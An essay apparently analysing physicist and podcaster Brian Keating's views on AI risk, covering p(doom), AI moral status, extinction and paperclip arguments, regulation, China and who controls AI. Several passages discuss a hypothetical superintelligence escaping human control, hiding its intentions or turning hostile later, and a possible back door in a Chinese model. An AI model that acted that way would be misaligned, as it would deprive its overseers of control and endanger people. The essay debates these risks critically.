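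Keating still uses AI and requires his students to use it. He compares banning it to banning spreadsheets twenty years ago. As a pilot, he would like an assistant to listen to the airport weather broadcast for him. He complained to McCormack that Anthropic's Claude Science had many tools for biology but none for cosmology. He now uses em dashes on purpose in his own writing, because people take them for a sign of AI and he was using them years before ChatGPT.

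His one firm limit is the Jewish Sabbath, which he spends with his family and community, entirely offline and without podcasting. The example shows that access to plentiful intelligence doesn't give a person the sense to use it well. It is weaker evidence about whether the machine has that sense, because Keating doesn't report asking a model whether he should work less.

The Sabbath also led Keating to ask Diamandis what happens to people who don't have to work. He pointed out that the fourth commandment includes six days of labour as well as a day of rest, and he reads both as obligations. He said abundance alone doesn't give anyone a purpose. Diamandis replied that for most of history people's job was to survive, and predicted a split between consumers, who will sit on the couch while robots bring them beer, and creators, who will use AI to make things. He said purpose and curiosity separate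 the two groups. Diamandis described the people who will be fine, but offered little to the ones Keating was asking about. Keating's own Sabbath is a better answer, because he finds a day without work full of meaning, though he might not if the other six days were empty too.

### What people might owe an AI

*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) explains that a moral patient is a being that matters for its own sake, and that consciousness or the capacity to suffer may be enough to make something one. Keating raised the subject jokingly, telling Yampolskiy he had heard that saying "please" to an AI wastes energy, so he just gives it orders. Yampolskiy shook his head, and Keating supposed that he would be the first to go when the machines took over. Yampolskiy said he expected to go first, with Keating perhaps second.

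Keating described a thought experiment by his friend Ira Wolfson, a physicist in Israel. In his retelling, people's treatment of an AI ranges from friendly conversation up to "level five", where they unplug it and cut it off from the internet until it becomes anxious. He said researchers had already tried versions of this.

The original story is different. *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (Wolfson, 2026) opens with an invented researcher, Sarah Chen, who has left a medical AI running for six hours with no data, tasks or company. It begins to ask repeatedly for input. Chen may have to make the AI suffer to learn whether it can. She ought to get its consent, but she can't tell whether it is able to consent without running the tests that need consent. Keating leaves out this circular problem, which is the point of the story.

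Wolfson proposes three tiers of protection. A system with no signs of inner experience would be treated with the same care as equipment. One that shows distress, preferences or self-reference would get graduated protection, and one that researchers have strong reason to think is conscious would get full moral consideration. He separately lists five capacities to assess, including agency and reasoning. Keating's "level five" may combine the two schemes.

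Wolfson relies on behaviour because theories of consciousness conflict and ethics committees can't judge a network's architecture. But a language model can produce pleas for help because it has read them. Isolation is also an odd test for such a model, which computes only when it has something to process and so isn't waiting when left alone or unplugged. Chen's scenario is a much better fit for an agent that keeps running on its own.

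In the debate with Mostaque, Keating said that if these systems are sentient, isolating them is a form of solitary confinement. He didn't say whether he thinks they are. He told McCormack that AI's "job is to serve humanity", a claim that would need defending if an AI could suffer. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* notes that philosophers disagree about whether it is permissible to create AI systems trained to be willing servants.

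Mostaque said on Into the Impossible that people owe AIs "beinghood, but not personhood", roughly what they owe a dog. He rejected personhood because he thinks AIs will become more capable than humans, but that is a worry about power and doesn't settle what they deserve. Yampolskiy had earlier told Keating that models may have rudimentary conscious states and that researchers should give them the benefit of the doubt. He said that sensory deprivation is among the worst forms of torture and that publishing a paper is a poor reason to inflict it. By the time of the debate, he had read Wolfson's paper and found it much like a standard university ethics review. He said that good living conditions for AI were "not a priority right now" when AI might destroy humanity. Yampolskiy's two answers are compatible, since declining to run an isolation experiment takes no time away from work on controlling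 AI.

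## How serious he finds extinction arguments, and whether AI can be regulated

Keating is less alarmed about AI than Yampolskiy or Mostaque. In their summer 2026 debate on Into the Impossible, he told them he was "much more Pollyannish than you guys". He added that he probably had no good reason for his optimism and was nowhere near their level of expertise.

Just before that, Keating had said that OpenAI distilling a Chinese model (training its own system on the Chinese model's outputs) would signal to him that AGI had arrived, or at least that open models, which anyone can download and run, were "truly a concern" for him. Mostaque replied that of course OpenAI would do that, because one Chinese model was already better at web design. By his own rule, Keating should then have worried more. Instead he argued that distillation dilutes models and told Mostaque, "You should be on my side."

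In an April 2026 interview with Emad Mostaque on *Into the Impossible*, Keating praised open release as "the ultimate peer review". His specific worry was about privacy and China, and he asked whether Qwen, a Chinese open model he used for private medical questions, might have a back door for the Chinese Communist Party. Mostaque replied that a downloaded model does nothing on its own, but that the danger changes once someone connects it to software that can act. The objection that open release arms "every psychopath" came from Yampolskiy in the later debate.

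Keating doesn't treat the subject as a joke, though. In their one-on-one episode of Into the Impossible, Yampolskiy asked him whether he would trust any large software package if one mistake would be fatal. Keating answered, "No, of course not."

### P(doom) and the Drake equation

Keating calls p(doom) "a poorly defined and almost nonsensical term" because it has no basis in measure theory, the mathematics underlying probability. Giving an event a probability requires listing the possible outcomes and dividing a total weight of one among them. People who quote a p(doom) haven't agreed on the outcomes. On Into the Impossible, Yampolskiy listed three meanings: everyone dies, about 90 percent of people die, or civilisation collapses but the population hardly changes.

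They often leave out the conditions too. Yampolskiy said that Tegmark gives a high figure for a world that builds superintelligence and a much more manageable one for a world that never does. A single p(doom) mixes the two:

P(doom) = P(doom | built) × P(built) + P(doom | not built) × P(not built)

Keating is right that a p(doom) number on its own is close to useless. Two people could both put the danger at 50 percent if someone builds superintelligence and 1 percent if nobody does. If one thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it will be built and the other thinks 20 percent, their p(doom)s are 45 percent and 11 percent, even though they agree completely about the danger in each case. Forecasters can avoid this confusion by stating the outcome, the condition and the date.

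His other complaint is that p(doom) resembles the Drake equation, which he teaches as "a parameterization of our ignorance" and which, he says, never comes with an error analysis. Even four steps are enough to produce a huge range, as this illustrative calculation with invented figures shows:

| Step, assuming the ones before it | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds superintelligence this century | 0.2 | 0.9 |
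| Its goals conflict with human survival | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| People fail to contain it | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Everyone dies as a result | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.0002 | 0.58 |

None of these ranges looks absurd by itself, but the answer runs from 0.02 percent to 58 percent. As a forecast, that is worthless.

It can still justify caution. With eight billion people alive, even the low figure amounts to 1.6 million expected deaths, and a precaution that removed a tenth of the risk would save 160,000 of them. That easily justifies safety testing, though it might not justify a permanent ban on advanced AI if the ban delayed enough medical research. A sceptic can make the risk negligible by putting the probability of one of the last three steps at one in a million, which cuts the low figure to 16 expected deaths. But the sceptic then has to explain why that step is so unlikely, rather than just object that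 the estimate has no error bars.

Keating already takes precautions without such a number. He told Yampolskiy that he listens to a recorded broadcast before landing his plane, in case an aircraft with a flat tyre is blocking the runway. He doesn't need to know the odds of that, because listening takes a minute and a collision could kill him.

In the debate, Yampolskiy said he would enter zeros in Keating's equation because people cannot predict, explain or control such systems. That confuses ignorance with probability, because a system that nobody controls could still be harmless. Mostaque put his own figure at 50 percent, "a coin toss", but said p(doom) was shorthand for how worried someone is. Keating gave no p(doom) of his own and invited Mostaque to decline the question, as he does himself when people ask whether he believes in aliens.

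### Disasters that haven't happened

Keating then said that someone 80 years ago who heard about today's nuclear weapons and AI would have put p(doom) at practically 100 percent. Yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in the wars since, and he thinks the world is now further from a nuclear holocaust. He gave no sign that he was playing devil's advocate.

Yampolskiy replied that the world had come very close to nuclear war at least twice and had been lucky. Only survivors can ask why they survived, so their survival tells them little about the odds. Even without that problem, 80 years is a short record. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, the world would still have a 45 percent chance of avoiding one for 80 years. Keating's evidence rules out the near-certainty he attributes to people in the 1940s, but it is compatible with a risk no pilot would accept.

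He also brought up Enrico Fermi's question about why nobody has met any aliens. He said one answer is that civilisations don't last long, which would make L, the lifetime term in the Drake equation, small. This is an odd reason for calm, because it suggests that ours may not last long. These weapons do sometimes worry Keating. He said he lost a couple of weeks of good sleep after hosting Annie Jacobsen, a journalist who writes about nuclear and biological war.

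His next example was recombinant DNA, a technique for splicing genes from different organisms. He introduced it by saying that he had to supply "some conflict", so it should count as devil's advocacy. By his account, scientists at Stanford invented the technique in 1971. People feared that it would make the perfect bioweapon, but 54 years later no such weapon had appeared.

Yampolskiy answered that Keating kept naming technologies that the world had coordinated to restrain. He mentioned a conference that appears in the transcript as "still on our", almost certainly Asilomar. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to some recombinant DNA (gene-splicing) experiments. At Asilomar in California the next year, they agreed on safety rules for most of the work and continued to forbid the most dangerous experiments. They paused first and resumed later with precautions, which is close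 to what people who want an AI pause are asking for. The biologists had a much easier task, since few laboratories could do the work and no trillion-dollar industry depended on it.

### Students, paperclips and consciousness

In one argument about superintelligence itself, Keating asked Yampolskiy whether he would also press pause on the Indian Institute of Technology, which Keating described as a million brilliant people with IQs far above average. He argued that if a data centre full of geniuses is frightening, a university full of them should be too.

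Yampolskiy said the students are at human level, perhaps 30 percent smarter than average, and that he fears systems smarter by millions of percent. He also rightly doubted Keating's numbers. Keating put the students four standard deviations above the mean, but on a normal curve only about one person in 32,000 is that far out, or roughly a quarter of a million people on Earth. The bigger weakness of the comparison is that students have their own plans and disagree with one another. Nobody can copy the best one 100,000 times overnight and set all the copies to work on the same goal. Keating posed this argument as a challenge, and it is hard to tell how much of it he believes.

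He seems more attached to his objection to Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, since he has put it to both Bostrom and Yampolskiy. He told Yampolskiy on Into the Impossible that he was trying to make him "relax a little bit". He argued that a machine can't engineer planets, so it will run short of metal. In his April interview with Mostaque, he called the scenario "really a silicon problem", but conceded that silicon is abundant.

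The limit is real but far too high to protect anyone. Earth's crust holds roughly 10²⁴ grams of iron, enough for about 10²⁴ small paperclips. A machine that used even a tiny share of that would wreck the places where people live. Scarcity could also make it more dangerous, because it would have to compete with people for the most accessible metal. Yampolskiy accepted that physics sets limits and mentioned the speed of light, which would stop a planet-sized computer from thinking as a unit. That offers little reassurance, because the computer's parts could drift into separate superintelligences, possibly hostile to one another.

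Keating also asked how people can be so scared of losing control of a superintelligence when they don't understand consciousness. He said this gap kept frustrating him and that neither Bostrom nor the philosopher David Chalmers had resolved it, so the puzzlement sounds like his own. Yampolskiy replied that he doesn't care how the Terminator chasing him feels on the inside. To be dangerous, a machine only needs to be good at reaching its goals. Not understanding something is usually a reason for more care, as with the plague, which people were right to fear centuries before they knew what caused it.

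### What could lower the estimate

Keating made a better objection, about evidence, when he told Mostaque on Into the Impossible that if a p(doom) can only ever go up, "that is the definition of pure doomerism". He said this as his own opinion, and probability theory supports him. Someone's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a researcher's p(doom) is 20 percent and an AI model has an even chance of passing a safety test. If a failure would raise the figure to 30 percent, a pass has to lower it to 10. Someone who raises the number after bad news but doesn't lower it after good news isn't treating it as a probability.

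Both guests said what would change their minds. Yampolskiy wants a paper or patent that explains how to control a superintelligence as it grows more capable. Mostaque wants to see AI models become calmer and more ethical when left alone, "freaking Buddhist" as he put it. Yampolskiy wouldn't accept Mostaque's evidence, because a system that is friendly today could turn on people later.

Yampolskiy had shown both openness and resistance to evidence in his solo episode. When Keating asked what he had been wrong about, Yampolskiy admitted that he had expected models like GPT-5.5 to do more damage than they have, but added that this didn't make his predictions incorrect. That is defensible, since his main claim concerns superintelligence, but Keating has reason to be suspicious. Keating also asked whether alien craft with living crews would count against the theory, because an advanced civilisation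 should send AI instead. Yampolskiy answered that the crews could be biological robots.

The AI safety researcher known as davidad, interviewed in Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, has lowered his p(doom) to 5 percent. He also regards the gradual loss of power by biological humans as "one hundred percent inevitable" and not necessarily bad. His lower estimate counts against Keating's complaint about the ratchet, but his case strongly supports Keating's complaint about the definition, because many people would call that loss of power doom.

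Keating had the same argument with Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. When Soares came on the podcast in 2026, Keating pressed him on what would change his p(doom) and whether language models could reach superintelligence at all. Soares replied that by the time an AI could pass the Einstein test, people would have almost no time left to act. This is a strong objection to using the test as an alarm, because a warning has to come before the danger, though the test may still be a good measure of originality. Keating summarized Soares's position fairly, stressing the "if" in the book's title and explaining that Soares thinks the current path leads to disaster, not that disaster is certain.

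His Into the Impossible episode with Hossenfelder of 20 November 2026 is titled *The TRUTH About AI Doom!*, but according to its chapter list, only about two and a half minutes are on AI risk, including a detour into supervolcanoes. One chapter heading reads "Why are influencers being paid to push AI doom?" Others concern new biological threats from access to AI knowledge and the idea that an intelligent AI might treat people like pets. Keating seems to have wanted the episode to cover both the suspicion about motives and the risks themselves.

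Payment might explain why someone spreads a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Yampolskiy uses the same argument against optimists, whose salaries depend on building AI. Keating has an interest too, because alarm attracts viewers. He gave his April interview with Mostaque, Into the Impossible's *AI Insider CEO* (2026), the subtitle *The Models Too Dangerous for You to See*.

### Rules, treaties and China

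Keating is more consistently pessimistic about regulation than about AI. He told Yampolskiy on Into the Impossible that he didn't know if he trusted the regulators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been asking governments to regulate his company, and Keating thought that was easy for a market leader to say. In his view, a leading company can "pull up the ladder" by backing rules that newcomers can't afford to meet, and oligarchs then get the regulation they want.

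That is a good objection to licensing schemes. It is weaker against the moratorium Yampolskiy wants, which would cover training general superintelligence but not narrow tools, because the leading companies would have to stop first. Yampolskiy said he normally opposes government intervention but makes an exception here because nobody knows how to control the product.

Keating's example of bad regulation is from flying. Besides making him listen to the runway broadcast, the rules keep pilots on a shared radio channel where only one person can talk at a time, so the pilot of a burning plane could be trying to call while Keating is giving his call sign. He said technology from the 1980s could fix this and blamed regulation for the delay. He has a point about outdated practice, but a shared channel also lets every pilot nearby hear the others, including those in old aircraft with cheap radios.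 Keating gave regulation some credit in the later debate, when he said his Tesla doesn't take a shortcut along the pavement "because of regulation", or at least because of its training.

He is blunter about international rules: "I see no path to global regulation. It's never happened in human history." Mostaque pointed to the agreements on bioweapons and nuclear proliferation. Keating answered that people still commit murder despite laws against it, that the Soviet Union had worked on bioweapons, and that risky research on pathogens continues.

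His claim that countries kept making bioweapons despite the treaties undercuts his argument from recombinant DNA, where he said the feared bioweapons never came. He could reconcile the two by saying that something other than treaties, such as fear of retaliation or the difficulty of controlling a germ, stopped the weapons from causing a global catastrophe. He would then have to show that the same thing will restrain AI companies, which make money by building more capable systems. If the treaties did help, regulation can work at least partly.

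The record suggests that arms treaties helped, but unevenly. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now, and the non-proliferation treaty, with its inspections, is part of the reason. The 1972 convention on biological weapons has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous programme.

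Keating's comparison with murder would be more persuasive if he considered how much harm a single violation could do. Laws against murder are worth having even though some people break them, but a ban on superintelligence might fail completely if one country broke it, at least if Yampolskiy is right that a single uncontrolled system could kill everyone. Such a ban would need inspections, and Mostaque said that developers can now train frontier models on thousands of chips, not millions, which makes the work easier to hide.

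China is Keating's main example of a country that wouldn't comply. He told Yampolskiy that America and Europe have laws on human cloning but that other countries "certainly do not", adding that Yampolskiy knew whom he meant. The example is close to backwards, since the United States has no federal ban on human cloning, whereas China made it a crime in 2021 to implant a cloned human embryo. Yampolskiy replied that China had imprisoned a scientist for cloning people, probably meaning He Jiankui, who went to prison for editing the genes of embryos.

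In the debate, Keating again doubted that China would join a pause and compared its AI models to the cheap solar panels it sold abroad, in his view at the expense of its own economy. Yampolskiy answered that nobody dies from cheap solar panels, and that leaders would stop out of self-interest if they knew that building superintelligence would kill them. Even if he is right, leaders don't know this, and a government that puts the risk at 10 percent and expects the winner to dominate the world might well keep racing. Yampolskiy's plan therefore depends on persuading governments that disaster is close to certain, and Keating calls such certainty nonsensical.

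Soares shares Yampolskiy's hope. *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025) discusses how the United States, China and other countries should work together to stop superintelligence. On the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Davidad takes a middle position. He thinks agreements to slow frontier development are no longer feasible, but that the United States and China could still agree to restrict misuse by keeping the most capable models behind filters instead of releasing them openly. Keating's doubts about China are a strong objection to a permanent halt, but a much weaker one to a limited deal like this, which would let both countries keep developing AI.

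### Who would hold the power

Keating often sounds more uneasy about powerful people than about machines. He told Yampolskiy on Into the Impossible that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was "increasingly concerning to me". As Keating recalled, Altman had compared the energy needed to raise a child to 18 with the much smaller amount an AI query uses. Keating, speaking as a father, thought this sounded malevolent. He asked whether he was now supposed to check that driving his child to school was worth more than a thousand web searches.

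Altman's talk of allocating "universal basic AI" to everyone also bothered Keating, because somebody has to do the allocating. Keating said sarcastically that Altman could control it as "the benevolent master of these things". Yampolskiy answered the point about energy, saying that AI is efficient and getting cheaper, but did not address the question of control.

Keating raised it again when they discussed alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people want. He asked whose goals those would be and pointed out that the Soviet Union, where Yampolskiy used to live, would have chosen very different goals than Kentucky, where he lives now. Yampolskiy agreed that people share no fixed set of values. He proposed giving each person a private virtual universe to run as they like. Keating said that seemed almost worse than a universe run by a superintelligence.

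If Keating distrusts regulators, AI executives and the Chinese government, he could favour spreading the technology widely instead. He raised this option with Yampolskiy in the debate on Into the Impossible, asking whether a patient, hidden superintelligence would be a reason to build an open, decentralised system for auditing AI. Yampolskiy said an audit can only show how a system behaves today. Keating also offered Mostaque a choice between two buttons, one to pause all frontier training permanently and one to release every frontier model to the public. Mostaque, who had given Stable Diffusion away, chose the pause. Keating asked his viewers which button they would press, but didn't say which he would.
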